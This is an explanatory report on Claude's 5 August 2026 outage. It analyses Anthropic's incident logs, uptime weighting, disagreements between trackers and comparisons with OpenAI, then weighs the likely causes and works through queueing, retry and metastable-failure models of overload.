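An incident in March 2026 was open longer than the outage of 5 August. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a copy of an entry from 26 and 27 March, gives 9 hours and 46 minutes for errors on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported a normal error rate about three hours before it closed that incident, so the two failures may have been similar in length. The 5 August outage was open longer than any other model failure in Pingoru's lists from 6 July to 7 October. The next longest, a failure of the older Opus 4.5 on 20 July, was open for 5 hours and 44 minutes.

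### From September to December

Pingoru counts 13 incidents in September and another 13 in the first 25 days of October, each at most half the August number. But the hours with an open incident rose from 38 in August to 112 in September and 165 in October.

Two entries account for nearly all of that rise. In September a Windows update stopped Cowork from running commands on users' computers, and Anthropic kept the incident open for four days until Microsoft released a fix. In October an entry about missing usage data in the Console stayed open for six days, although requests to the models worked normally. Without these two, September had about 13 hours of open incidents and October about 16.

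Either Claude became more reliable in the autumn or Anthropic logged fewer of its small faults. The grades give some support to the second explanation. In August Anthropic graded most model failures as minor, even ones that lasted for hours. From 3 September to 6 October, every model failure in Pingoru's list is graded major, including one of 15 minutes on 5 October that affected only Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Small failures are unlikely to have stopped while short, serious ones continued. More likely, staff had begun opening incidents only for more serious failures, or had changed how they labelled products.

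That makes the "minor" grade of 5 August harder to compare with later grades, but the change did not last. Anthropic graded a 40-minute failure of Fable 5 on 21 October as minor, and gave the same grade when it opened an incident for Fable 5.1 on 8 November, according to Pingoru's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) records a billing incident lasting 1 hour and 14 minutes, in which delays in crediting customers' accounts left some people unable to use Claude after they had paid.

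### What an uptime of 99.36% contains

On 26 August, Anthropic's status page listed claude.ai's uptime over the previous 90 days as 99.36%. The figure had been 99.23% in March, so reliability had changed little by this measure.

Downtime of 0.64% over 90 days (2,160 hours) comes to 13.8 hours. The main incident of 5 August lasted 7.1 hours, which would be just over half of that total if it counted in full. But Statuspage counts only 30% of the time spent in a partial outage, and none of the time spent in degraded performance. The last two columns show how much of each product's downtime the incident would account for under two different labels.

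| Product | 90-day uptime, 26 August | Downtime counted | Share from 5 August if a major outage | Share if a partial outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 99.36% | 13.8 h | 52% | 15% |
| Claude Code | 99.38% | 13.4 h | 53% | 16% |
| Claude API | 99.46% | 11.7 h | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Cowork | 99.47% | 11.4 h | 62% | 19% |

The Console stood at 99.87% and Claude for Government at 100%. Neither was among the products affected on 5 August.

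The "major outage" column does not apply unless staff overrode the minor grade or edited the downtime later. Without such a change, the incident reduced any product's uptime by at most 2.1 hours, and possibly not at all. The much shorter failure of 21 July may have reduced uptime more. Anthropic graded that failure as critical, which under Statuspage's rules means a major outage of every affected product. It was open for 2 hours and 43 minutes, so if the labels stayed in place throughout, it reduced each affected product's uptime by 2.7 hours.

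The coloured bars above each figure could show which label Anthropic used on 5 August. Atlassian sets a day's colour by its counted minutes, and more than 60 turns the bar fully red. A partial outage of 428 minutes counts as 128 minutes, so it would turn the bar red, while degraded performance would leave it green. The bar for 5 August stayed on the page until early November, so an image of the page saved before then would show its colour.

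A long incident can have little or no effect on the uptime figure if it gets the mildest label. Anthropic's suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June took up 19 days, or 456 hours, of the same 90-day window. If Anthropic had labelled claude.ai as partly out for that time, the suspension alone would have counted as 137 hours of downtime and pulled uptime below 94%. The page showed 99.36%, so the suspension must have counted for little or nothing.

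The weights are a widely used convention. GitHub, the code-hosting company, lists the same three in *Bringing more transparency to GitHub's status page*. It also explains that it used to classify every incident as at least a partial outage and has now added a "degraded performance" state. This change should raise its published uptime even if its servers fail as often as before.

GitHub's definitions are more specific than Atlassian's. For GitHub, degraded performance includes intermittent errors on "a small percentage of requests", while a partial outage makes a significant portion of the service unavailable. If Anthropic's staff use the labels similarly, which is only a guess, most requests succeeded on 5 August.

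The company incident.io sells a rival status page that counts a partial outage as full downtime, according to the documentation page *Status Pages*. By that rule, claude.ai's uptime figure on 26 August would have been between 97.9% and 99.4%. The lower figure applies if all of the counted downtime came from partial outages, because the 13.8 counted hours would then represent 46 hours of partial outage.

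A better measure would ignore labels and count requests. If a share f of all requests failed during the 7.13 hours, and traffic was steady, the outage lowered the 90-day success rate by

f × 7.13 / 2,160.

The loss is 0.03 percentage points if one request in ten fails and 0.30 points if nine in ten fail. Anthropic could easily calculate the actual loss from its own records.

### Why the trackers disagree

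Anyone who looks up Claude's reliability on a tracker may find a far worse figure than Anthropic's, or a better one.

| Tracker | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Canivibe | 24 August | 98.15% uptime over 90 days |
| Outage.Report | 24 August | 14 hours of downtime in 12 months |
| APIStatus.watch | 23 October | 85.33% uptime over 90 days |
| Pingoru | Late October | 70.83% uptime over 90 days |

APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?* (2026) seems to count any time with an open incident as downtime, whatever the incident's label. By that method, Pingoru's monthly figures for August, September and most of October add up to 315 hours of downtime out of 2,055 (15%), or about 85% uptime. Nearly half of the 315 hours come from the October entry about usage data.

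Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) gives the lowest uptime figure, 70.83%, which is hard to reconcile with the outage hours Pingoru reports. It may add up downtime for each affected product separately, or count whole days as down. Whatever the method, the figure doesn't show that three in ten requests failed.

Canivibe's *Is Claude (Anthropic) down?* (2026) covers only the API and Claude Code. Its uptime figure of 98.15% is roughly what Anthropic's own figures would give if almost all the downtime came from partial outages and Canivibe counted partial outages as full downtime. Outage.Report's low total covers only the 17 events in a year that drew enough complaints for the site to record them.

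Incident counts vary as much as the percentages do, and none of the counts below matches the claim that 5 August brought Anthropic's 164th incident of the year. Pingoru's monthly totals make the main incident the 198th since the start of April. A version of the same page from about ten days earlier lists 166 outages between 18 March and early October, and counting back through that list makes the main incident roughly the 134th. Neither Pingoru total covers January and February. StatusGator's *Anthropic Outage History* lists 326 incidents since January 2025. The figure of 164 is most likely one tracker's running total, with that tracker's own starting date and gaps.

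Several things push the counts apart:

- Some trackers record one incident twice. IsDown has the main incident of 5 August under "Claude" and again under "Anthropic".
- Some leave incidents out. Pulsetic has a major failure of three models on 3 September, open for almost three hours, which is missing from Pingoru's list.
- The scope differs. Pingoru counts 44 incidents in July on its page for claude.ai and 54 on its page for Anthropic as a whole.
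- Many entries have little to do with whether the models work. Anthropic's log includes late credits, a broken link to Google Calendar and a faulty security certificate on the status page itself.

The trackers can also differ on how severe a failure was. Pingoru lists the Opus 5 failure of 26 July as major, while NoCrash lists it as a "smaller problem". For a failure the next day, NoCrash gives the more serious grade. Anthropic may have changed both grades after NoCrash copied them. Both trackers grade the 5 August outage as minor.

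### Claude and ChatGPT

Pingoru also copies OpenAI's status page, so the two services can be roughly compared over the same months. The OpenAI figures in the table come from Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026). "Hours" means hours with at least one incident open.

| 2026 | Anthropic: incidents | Anthropic: hours | OpenAI: incidents | OpenAI: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 49 | 44 | 29 | 79 |
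| May | 41 | 59 | 30 | 134 |
| June | 48 | 371 | 31 | 358 |
| July | 54 | 137 | 35 | 433 |
| August | 26 | 38 | 22 | 64 |
| September | 13 | 112 | 40 | 129 |

Anthropic logged more incidents than OpenAI in every month until September, but OpenAI's stayed open longer, averaging 6.4 hours over the six months compared with 3.3 for Anthropic's. Both companies had their fewest incident hours in August, despite the Claude outage on 5 August.

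OpenAI's total covers a wider range of products, including advertising tools, billing exports and the help centre, and one entry of nearly four days is about declined Mastercards. It is fairer to compare the APIs alone. By late October Pingoru had recorded 193 incidents affecting the Claude API, against 99 in its *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026). OpenAI's API had only three incidents in August, lasting 11 hours in all.

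Pingoru also revises its past figures. A copy of its OpenAI page from late October gives 243 hours for May, but three weeks later the figure was 134. Small differences between the two companies in this table are therefore not meaningful.

OpenAI's own uptime figures look much better than Anthropic's. For December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% for ChatGPT and 99.99% for its APIs. But it adds that these are averages across all models, subscription tiers and types of error. Such averages hide failures like the one on 5 August, when some models returned errors and others did not. A customer's chosen model could be down for a day with little effect on the average.

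Both companies also decide for themselves what to log. A company that logs every ten-minute fault will look less reliable than one that waits an hour to see whether the fault goes away. Only outside measurements, made by sending the same requests to both services around the clock, would remove that problem.

### Whether failures come in clusters

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (2025), Chu and colleagues collected incident data for eight services from three companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Pingoru's figures from April to August 2026 show the same pattern. They also found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic followed weekly and monthly cycles, and that OpenAI was better at keeping a failure in one service from spreading to the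 others.

The weekly cycle is easy to see in August 2026. Ten of the month's 31 days fell on a weekend, but only one failure began on a weekend day, Sunday 16 August. Possible reasons include that people use Claude less at weekends, that engineers probably change less software then, and that small faults are less likely to reach the log when fewer staff are at work.

The incidents also bunch together within the month. Anthropic opened seven from 3 to 5 August, none in the next six days, and 13 from 12 to 20 August. If incidents were independent and equally likely every day, the variance of the daily count would be about equal to its mean. In August it was 1.5 times the mean, and merging the duplicate of 16 August and the two incidents of 5 August hardly changes that ratio. This suggests some clustering, but the weekly cycle accounts for part of it, and one month is a small sample.

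Recovery times vary widely, so the "typical" length of an incident depends on how it is calculated. APIStatus.watch puts it at 1 hour and 11 minutes, close to the August median, while Pingoru puts it at four hours. Pingoru's figure is probably a mean, since its incidents from April to October were open for an average of 3.8 hours. The 19-day suspension in June accounts for about half of that average.

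The finding about isolation still seems to hold for Claude as well. Pingoru's tallies for each product imply that the average Anthropic incident affected more than three of its products, as expected of products that share the same models.

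## What caused it: engineers' accounts of this and similar failures

By 07:05 UTC on 5 August, Anthropic's engineers had identified the cause of the errors, but the company appears never to have published it. Any explanation is therefore an inference from which models failed, how long the repair took, the capacity message Douïeb saw, and engineers' explanations of similar failures.

The repair time is the most useful of these clues, because it suggests that engineers could recognise the problem of 5 August but not quickly fix it. Anthropic announced a fix at 13:08, six hours and three minutes after saying it knew the cause. On 24 August, it identified a cause 21 minutes after its first note, and the errors ended 2 hours and 9 minutes later. Anthropic has published neither cause.

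The four models are also all numbered 5, unlike Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8, an older model that was still in service and failed on 24 August. The four may have shared software or hardware that the older models did not use. But models did not always fail by generation. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5* (2026), the log entry for an incident on 27 July, records a new model and an older one failing together for about an hour.

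The table sets out what one would expect to see under four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Models that fail | Duration | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand exceeds capacity | The most popular, in busy hours | Until demand falls or the company adds chips; likely to recur | Capacity messages, slow answers |
| Faulty software rollout | Those running the new software | Until staff reverse it, often within an hour or two | Errors of any kind, or bad answers |
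| Fault at a cloud or chip supplier | Those on the affected hardware | Until the supplier repairs it or staff move the models | Server errors, time-outs, capacity messages |
| Routing error | Those whose requests go to the wrong servers | Until staff correct the routing | Bad answers, or capacity messages while other servers stand idle |

### What a capacity message can prove

Let D be the number of requests that arrive each second, and C the number that the working servers can handle. When D is greater than C, the share of requests that must fail is

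f = 1 − C / D.

Suppose the servers can handle 100 requests a second. If demand rises to 125, 20% of requests fail. If demand stays at 100 but a fault removes a fifth of the servers, C falls to 80 and 20% fail again. The user gets the same message in both cases. (The formula leaves out retries, which add to D and can prolong an overload.)

The fault doesn't need to involve broken hardware. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft engineers could cause an outage during maintenance by configuring far fewer copies of a model than were needed. Users would have faced a shortage even though the company owned enough chips.

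A service can run short of computing power even with all its servers available and no extra users. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an engineer on Anthropic's reliability team, explains how this happens. Claude processes the whole prompt and saves the intermediate results in a store called the KV cache, which it then uses to produce each new token without reprocessing the prompt. The cache can take up gigabytes and is easy to break. When Anthropic loses it, the servers have to reprocess a great many prompts, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside.

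Palcuie's graphs of such incidents show requests roughly doubling when errors appear, then both falling together, which looks like a rush of users. Palcuie regularly asks Claude to help investigate failures, and each time Claude has read this graph as a capacity problem and recommended more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times and expects that a new colleague would make the same mistake. Palcuie says this kind of incident happens "quite often" with Claude.

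Even people with Anthropic's internal graphs can confuse a lost cache with a shortage of chips, so nobody can tell which one occurred from a single screenshot. Douïeb's message still suggests that the servers available for the chosen model could not keep up at that moment, and it is slight evidence against a fault that simply crashed requests.

### Too little capacity for the demand

Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $30 billion, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025, and quoted a company statement that more capacity would come online in the following months. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (timpera, 2026), a reader asked whether the outages had a common trend. A member of Anthropic's reliability team, posting as palcu, blamed "unprecedented growth".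 Palcu wrote that engineers would normally have time to rebuild systems before traffic outgrew them, but Anthropic sometimes had to rebuild them while they were in use.

Anthropic also had "capacity and reliability problems" through much of July and August 2025, a year before the outage, according to Todd Underwood, its head of reliability, quoted by InfoQ.

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen something more like 80-fold growth in revenue and usage. Gergely reports the remark in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. He also reports that Anthropic was to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX's AI business, with more than 220,000 NVIDIA graphics processors. Gergely makes the reasonable guess that some of Anthropic's unpopular decisions that spring, such as removing Claude Code from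 some cheap subscriptions, may have been ways to save computing power.

The new supply may not have left much spare capacity by August. Along with the Colossus deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on its paid plans, stopped reducing them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and substantially raised API limits for Opus models. It then launched Opus 5, which was in service by 26 July, when Anthropic logged errors on it. A new model attracts users and needs chips, which the company must buy, rent or take from other models. A shortage on 5 August would not have been surprising.

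The timing doesn't fit a simple surge in demand, however. Anthropic opened the incident at 12:05 a.m. in California, but a service short of chips should fail during the American working day and recover at night. Of the 26 incidents in August, 19 opened between noon and midnight UTC, which roughly covers that working day.

Anthropic announced its fix on 5 August as American demand was rising, and the fix apparently held through the busiest hours, apart from the second incident on Opus 5. The company then opened no incidents for six days. Perhaps the fix was to add chips, which would explain both the recovery and the quiet days that followed. But something other than ordinary demand probably started the outage.

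One customer could have caused an unusual surge at night. Chen and colleagues mention a case in which a single user's requests overloaded a Microsoft service until engineers temporarily limited that user's request rate. But limiting one customer should not take six hours.

### A faulty software change

Anthropic has published more about its software mistakes than about any other kind of failure, but most of those mistakes made Claude's answers worse without making Claude unavailable.

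IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) records the clearest example. On 25 August 2025 Anthropic released a new version of its inference stack, the software that runs the trained models. Some users of Opus 4.1 then got less intelligent or malformed answers for 56 and a half hours, until engineers reversed the release. The engineers later found that Opus 4 had the same problem.

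The next month Anthropic published an engineering post-mortem on three bugs. InfoQ lists them as the routing error described earlier, a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips, and a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The wrong setting corrupted answers from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. These dates closely match those of the faulty release, so the wrong setting was probably the same fault. The compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

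Willison (2025), a software engineer and blogger, quotes the company, which blamed the bugs alone and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Three unrelated changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April 2026 caused a similar problem, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected different users at different times. The API and the models were unaffected, and Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

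These faults lasted for days or weeks because requests kept succeeding, so engineers had to work out from a confusing mix of complaints that something was wrong. A bad release that made requests fail would normally set off an alarm within minutes, and staff could go back to the previous version. Microsoft's engineers often roll back in this way because writing and testing new code takes longer. Chen and colleagues found that rollbacks ended 15.2% of the severe incidents in their sample and code fixes only 7.6%, although code bugs had caused 21.5%.

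A bad release would explain why the four newest models failed together, if they ran the same new software. It would also explain how staff knew the cause when they opened the incident, since engineers generally know what they have just changed. But it doesn't explain why repairs took six hours. The timing is also slightly odd, because companies seldom release software at midnight, though Anthropic has engineers in London, where it was 8:05 a.m.

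An older bug fits better, because engineers would have no recent change to reverse. Palcuie describes one from New Year's Eve, when errors began to rise on Opus 4.5. The faulty image-handling code had been in use for weeks, but it failed only when a request contained exactly 22 images. That night about 200 accounts started sending such requests. They were among roughly 4,000 accounts, created at nine a minute, that appeared to be part of a fraud.

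In such a case engineers may know exactly what is wrong and still need hours to write a fix, test it and install it on every server. Anthropic wrote on 5 August that a fix had been "deployed", the usual word for releasing software, but used "implemented" in its notes of 26 July and of 18 and 19 August. This difference slightly supports that explanation, though it may only mean that different people wrote the notes.

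### A fault at a supplier

Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so its models can fail because of a problem in someone else's data centre. The company has blamed a supplier, or its cloud infrastructure, for at least three long disruptions.

The longest of these incidents was on 8 August 2024. The first note in Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Opus* (2024) is from 06:15 UTC, but the company did not trace the errors to its infrastructure provider until 16:03. Google was working on the same problem, because customers using Claude through its cloud were also getting errors. The models recovered later that afternoon, then began failing again. Anthropic moved free users to the smaller Haiku 3 and later cut them off for 36 minutes. It closed the incident after more than 18 hours.

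Haiku 3 was evidently working well enough to take the extra users that day, so a supplier's fault doesn't have to affect every model. On 5 August Haiku was again not on Anthropic's list. Small models need fewer chips and are easier to run on whatever hardware still works, though Haiku may have been running somewhere else on both days.

The disruption of 3 October 2025 lasted two and a half hours. In *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025), Anthropic blamed an error at an "upstream provider" that exposed an unexpected fault in Anthropic's own systems. That fault also slowed the recovery. The Console failed along with the other products, which suggests the problem was in something they all used. The Console was not affected on 5 August 2026, so that outage probably did not involve so broad a failure.

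The closest match is the long failure of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 26 and 27 March 2026. In the Hacker News discussion, palcu quoted Anthropic's explanation that network performance had deteriorated within its cloud infrastructure and that parts of the system that serves Claude could no longer communicate properly. Engineers ended the errors by moving the affected work to healthy infrastructure. Anthropic did not explain why the network had deteriorated or whether a supplier was at fault.

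A failure of this kind would explain most of what happened on 5 August. Engineers might quickly see that part of a network was failing, then spend hours finding enough free chips elsewhere and loading very large models onto them. The remaining servers would reject some requests because they lacked capacity, while models on other hardware would keep working.

It would also make the failure worse as the day went on. In the earlier example, a fault left capacity for 80 requests a second. If 85 a second arrived in the early morning, about 6% would fail, and if 100 a second arrived later, 20% would. That would fit the trouble French journalists noticed around lunchtime, although complaints normally rise during the day.

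Supplier failures can easily last seven hours. Willison (2025) quotes Amazon's account of one that lasted 14 and a half hours in October 2025, after two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other. The program maintained the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database. One copy, running unusually late, replaced a new list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which removed every address for the database's entry point in one region.

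McNeal reported trouble only at Anthropic on 5 August, so a general breakdown at Amazon or Google is unlikely. Such a breakdown would have made news because it would have affected thousands of companies. A smaller fault in machines that only Anthropic was renting could have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

### Routing and login errors

If the system that distributes requests sends too many to one group of servers, users get capacity errors while other servers have room. This kind of routing error could produce the message Douïeb saw and a failure that people noticed only now and then. But engineers can usually correct it by changing a setting once they have found it, so it is hard to explain why the failure would have lasted six hours. The error would also have had to affect four models at once but not Haiku.

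Login faults produce a different pattern, as on 16 August. According to 凤凰网's *Claude出现大规模服务故障，旗下多项服务无法登录/无法加载* (2026), a Chinese news report, some users could not sign in to claude.ai, Claude Code or Cowork from about 21:58 UTC. Pages then failed to load and requests failed to finish. Anthropic's status page showed a major outage for those three products but still listed the API and the Console as working. Anthropic had not named a cause when the report appeared. Login was almost certainly not the problem on 5 August, because that outage also affected the API and Anthropic named particular models.

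### Models that recover last

Opus 5 still had errors on 5 August after Anthropic had announced its fix for all four models. Other failures that summer ended in much the same way:

- On 16 June, according to a machine-written summary by IsDown, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes. Opus 4.8 continued to fail at that rate for another 80 minutes.
- On 16 July most models were recovering by 20:58 UTC, but Anthropic was still working on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reported that success rates had recovered at 22:01.
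- On 18 August Anthropic first reported errors across its models, then narrowed the report to Opus 5 after 52 minutes.

If a model is already close to capacity when it loses servers, requests to it will keep failing until nearly all of those servers are back. Large models also take longer to load. Either effect would make the biggest and busiest models recover last, whatever caused the outage. On 24 August, though, Opus 5 and Fable 5 stabilised while Anthropic was still working on other models, perhaps because engineers had given those two priority.

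Scarce capacity may therefore have lengthened the outage of 5 August without starting it. Palcuie argues that such combinations of causes are normal, and that engineers are wrong to look for one root cause, because a serious failure needs several weaknesses at once. A network fault that would go unnoticed in a data centre with spare capacity could disrupt a full one for hours.

The 16 June summary is also one of the few that include an error rate. "Elevated errors" in that case meant that one request in ten failed, and the incident was graded minor, like the one on 5 August.

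### What usually goes wrong at another provider

Microsoft runs AI models for many customers, and its engineers and research partners have published two studies of what makes them fail. Chen and colleagues examined severe incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services that included Azure OpenAI, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Company policy prevented them from publishing the number of incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft inference platform from April to June 2025.

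| Chen and colleagues | Share | Ranganathan and colleagues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Inference engine | 60% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Infrastructure | 20% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Model configuration | 16% |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | Operations | 4% |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% | | |

The two sets of figures look inconsistent mainly because their categories differ. Ranganathan and colleagues counted time-outs and exhausted resources as failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests. These categories describe how the engine failed more than why. An engine can run out of memory because of a bug, a burst of traffic or a badly chosen limit. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the same symptom could have many causes.

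How incidents were fixed may be a better guide to how often shortages cause them. Microsoft's engineers ended 15 of the 156 incidents, just under 10%, by adding capacity. In the older sample, they added servers in 6.3% of cases and raised a configured limit, such as a time-out, in another 5.4%. These figures probably understate shortages, since some end when demand falls, and in almost half of the 156 incidents staff only monitored the problem. Anthropic was growing unusually fast, so shortages may cause a larger share of its failures than of Microsoft's.

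Routing rarely seems to be the main cause. Unbalanced routing accounted for only one of the 156 incidents, based on the percentages that Ranganathan and colleagues give.

The failure of 5 August affected four models at once, while all but six of the 156 incidents in Microsoft's sample affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a particular model or service. Four models failing together suggests a problem in something they shared, but with so few wider failures, the sample offers little evidence about which shared part is most likely to break.

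Seven hours was not unusually long. In April 2025 a quarter of Microsoft's incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to repair, and in May a quarter took more than about 49 hours. Repairs that needed new code or a new configuration took longest, because engineers had to test the changes first.

Ranganathan and colleagues also briefly describe two failures. In one, bursts of traffic overwhelmed models that handle images or long reasoning. The system had the wrong balance of graphics and ordinary processors, its caches were under pressure, and some customers were sending requests with unusually demanding settings. Users got rate-limit errors, server errors and time-outs. Engineers stabilised the service by capping the number of requests that could wait in line, changing how requests were grouped, adjusting the number of model copies and limiting how fast individual customers could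 send requests. A good part of the remedy was managing the work better, although someone who saw only the error messages could reasonably have blamed a shortage of chips.

In the other, the outer layer of the service timed out on long requests and returned an error, although the model went on to finish the answer. Engineers began sending answers in pieces to keep the connection active. One customer's rate of time-outs fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Douïeb's long wait before an error looks similar, but the capacity message suggests that the request never got an answer.

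Most likely, a fault on 5 August removed part of the capacity behind the newest models, and engineers needed hours to restore it or move the models elsewhere. A network or hardware problem like the one in March fits the long repair and the capacity message slightly better than an old software bug does. A surge in demand alone is less likely because of the hour when the trouble began. A bad release is also less likely, because staff could probably have reversed it before midday in Paris. The evidence is thin, though, and either a surge or a bad release could still turn out to be the cause.

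## How overload can keep a model service failing for hours

An overload can outlast the fault that started it, so most requests may still fail after engineers have repaired the fault and brought every server back. Anthropic has published nothing that shows this happened on 5 August. But a fault had probably removed some of the capacity behind the newest models that morning, and a lasting overload is one possible reason why errors could continue for hours after staff knew the cause.

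### Why a model service has little slack

Websites that run on ordinary servers can often rent more within minutes. Chips that can run the largest models are scarcer, and AI companies generally commit to them months ahead, so there may be none to rent when a service fails.

Even when chips are available, staff have to load the model onto them. Anthropic has not published the size of its models, but copying a one-terabyte model over a connection that carries two gigabytes a second would take more than eight minutes. The new servers then start with empty caches. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from Google's handbook on reliability, warns that some services cannot handle their normal load until their caches have filled.

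Memory for the KV cache is also limited, and agents need a lot of it. An agent alternates between calling the model and using tools, and it resends the growing conversation with every call. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on coding tasks in which the median call contained 25,600 tokens, of which 98% had already appeared in the previous call. The test system's cache held about 1.09 million tokens, enough for 42 conversations of that length. While an agent waits for a tool to finish, its conversation needs no computing power but still needs its place in the cache, because the next call will soon arrive.

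### How delays grow near the limit

The simplest model of a queue has one server, requests that arrive at random, and service times that vary randomly around an average. If the server can handle μ requests a second and λ arrive, the mean time that a request spends waiting and being processed is

T = 1 / (μ − λ).

With a capacity of 100 requests a second, the mean response time is 0.02 seconds when 50 requests arrive each second and 0.2 seconds when 95 do. Traffic nearly doubles, but responses take ten times as long. At 99 requests a second, the mean reaches one second. Claude's answers take far longer than this, and its servers work on many requests at once, so only the shape of the curve applies to Claude. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* describes the same shape in load tests at Amazon, where response times rise slowly at first and then very fast.

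If 95 requests arrive each second and capacity falls from 100 to 96, the mean time also rises, from 0.2 seconds to one second. If capacity falls to 90, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing by five requests a second and contains 18,000 after an hour.

Suppose engineers then restore the full capacity of 100. The service can clear only five requests a second from the backlog, so it needs another hour to catch up. In general, a backlog of S requests takes S / (μ − λ) seconds to clear, and Lu and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for agents' tasks. If only 50 new requests were arriving each second, the same backlog would clear in six minutes. Even without retries, then, a service that runs nearly full recovers slowly from a small shortage.

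### What retries add

In practice, few senders would wait in such a queue. Either the service rejects requests it cannot handle, or the sender's software stops waiting. In either case, the software usually tries again.

Take the same shortage, with capacity for 90 requests a second and 95 new ones arriving. Assume that software retries each failure up to three times, that attempts fail independently, and that a rejection costs the servers nothing. If p is the chance that an attempt fails, a request fails for good with probability p⁴. The servers complete 90 requests a second, so

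95 × (1 − p⁴) = 90,

which gives a p of about 0.48. Each request then needs 1 + p + p² + p³ attempts on average, or about 1.8, and the servers receive about 173 attempts a second.

Retries leave users no worse off, since five requests in every 95 fail with or without them. But they almost double the traffic without any new users, and nearly half of all attempts now fail. Palcuie's graphs of Claude incidents show a similar pattern.

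Three retries is a moderate assumption. Anthropic says its official software kit for developers makes two by default, while Claude Code makes up to ten. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. In Google's example, three layers that each make up to four attempts can turn one click into 64 attempts on the database underneath.

### When restoring the servers is not enough

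Failed attempts can also use capacity, as when a server starts work on a request and the sender gives up before it finishes. Suppose that, in the example, each failure uses 30% as much capacity as a success. Once every attempt is failing, 95 new requests a second produce 380 attempts, which need as much capacity as 114 successful requests. The service will stay overloaded even after engineers restore its full capacity of 100, although it handled the same 95 new requests a second before the fault.

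With these numbers, new requests would have to fall below about 77 a second before the service could recover by itself. If every sender made ten retries, as Claude Code can, the service could get stuck in overload even if a failed request used only a tenth as much capacity as a successful one.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A metastable failure begins when a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a loss of servers, overloads a system already running near its limit. Some sustaining effect, such as retries, then keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, recommended the paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

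*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 likely cases at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Where the reports gave a duration, it was most often four to ten hours.

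The main incident of 5 August falls within that range, but this is weak evidence that it was metastable. Huang and colleagues studied only failures serious enough for a public report, and Microsoft's AI incidents often lasted longer for more ordinary reasons. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. A metastable failure also usually leaves a system doing very little useful work, whereas many requests to Claude probably succeeded on 5 August. If this kind of overload played a part, it more likely affected some groups of servers than all of them.

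### Experiments with language models

Two experiments published in November 2026 produced metastable failures in systems that run language models. Both used only one or two processors and small open models, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen at a large provider.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, sent requests to one NVIDIA processor at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60%. Their test program gave up on each attempt after two minutes. Without retries, service returned to normal eight or nine minutes after the surge. With up to three retries, none of the requests that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge got an answer in time. Each request had become four attempts, raising the load from 60% of capacity to 240%. The processor was still finishing requests at 95%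 to 98% of its capacity, but the test program had already given up on them.

Zhang and Wang tested three models with a system that stopped work on a request when its sender gave up, but still only 12% to 38% of the later requests got an answer. Their detailed traces of one model suggest that retries spent too long in the queue. A retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its own two-minute limit, so the processor began reading the prompt and then had to abandon it. About four-fifths of the prompt text it processed belonged to requests that it later dropped.

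All three models recovered from a smaller surge of 1.5 times capacity, despite the retries. That surge left a backlog of about 54 seconds, well within the two minutes that senders would wait, while the larger surge left a backlog of about three minutes. A service therefore seems to get trapped in overload only when its backlog reaches about the time senders are willing to wait.

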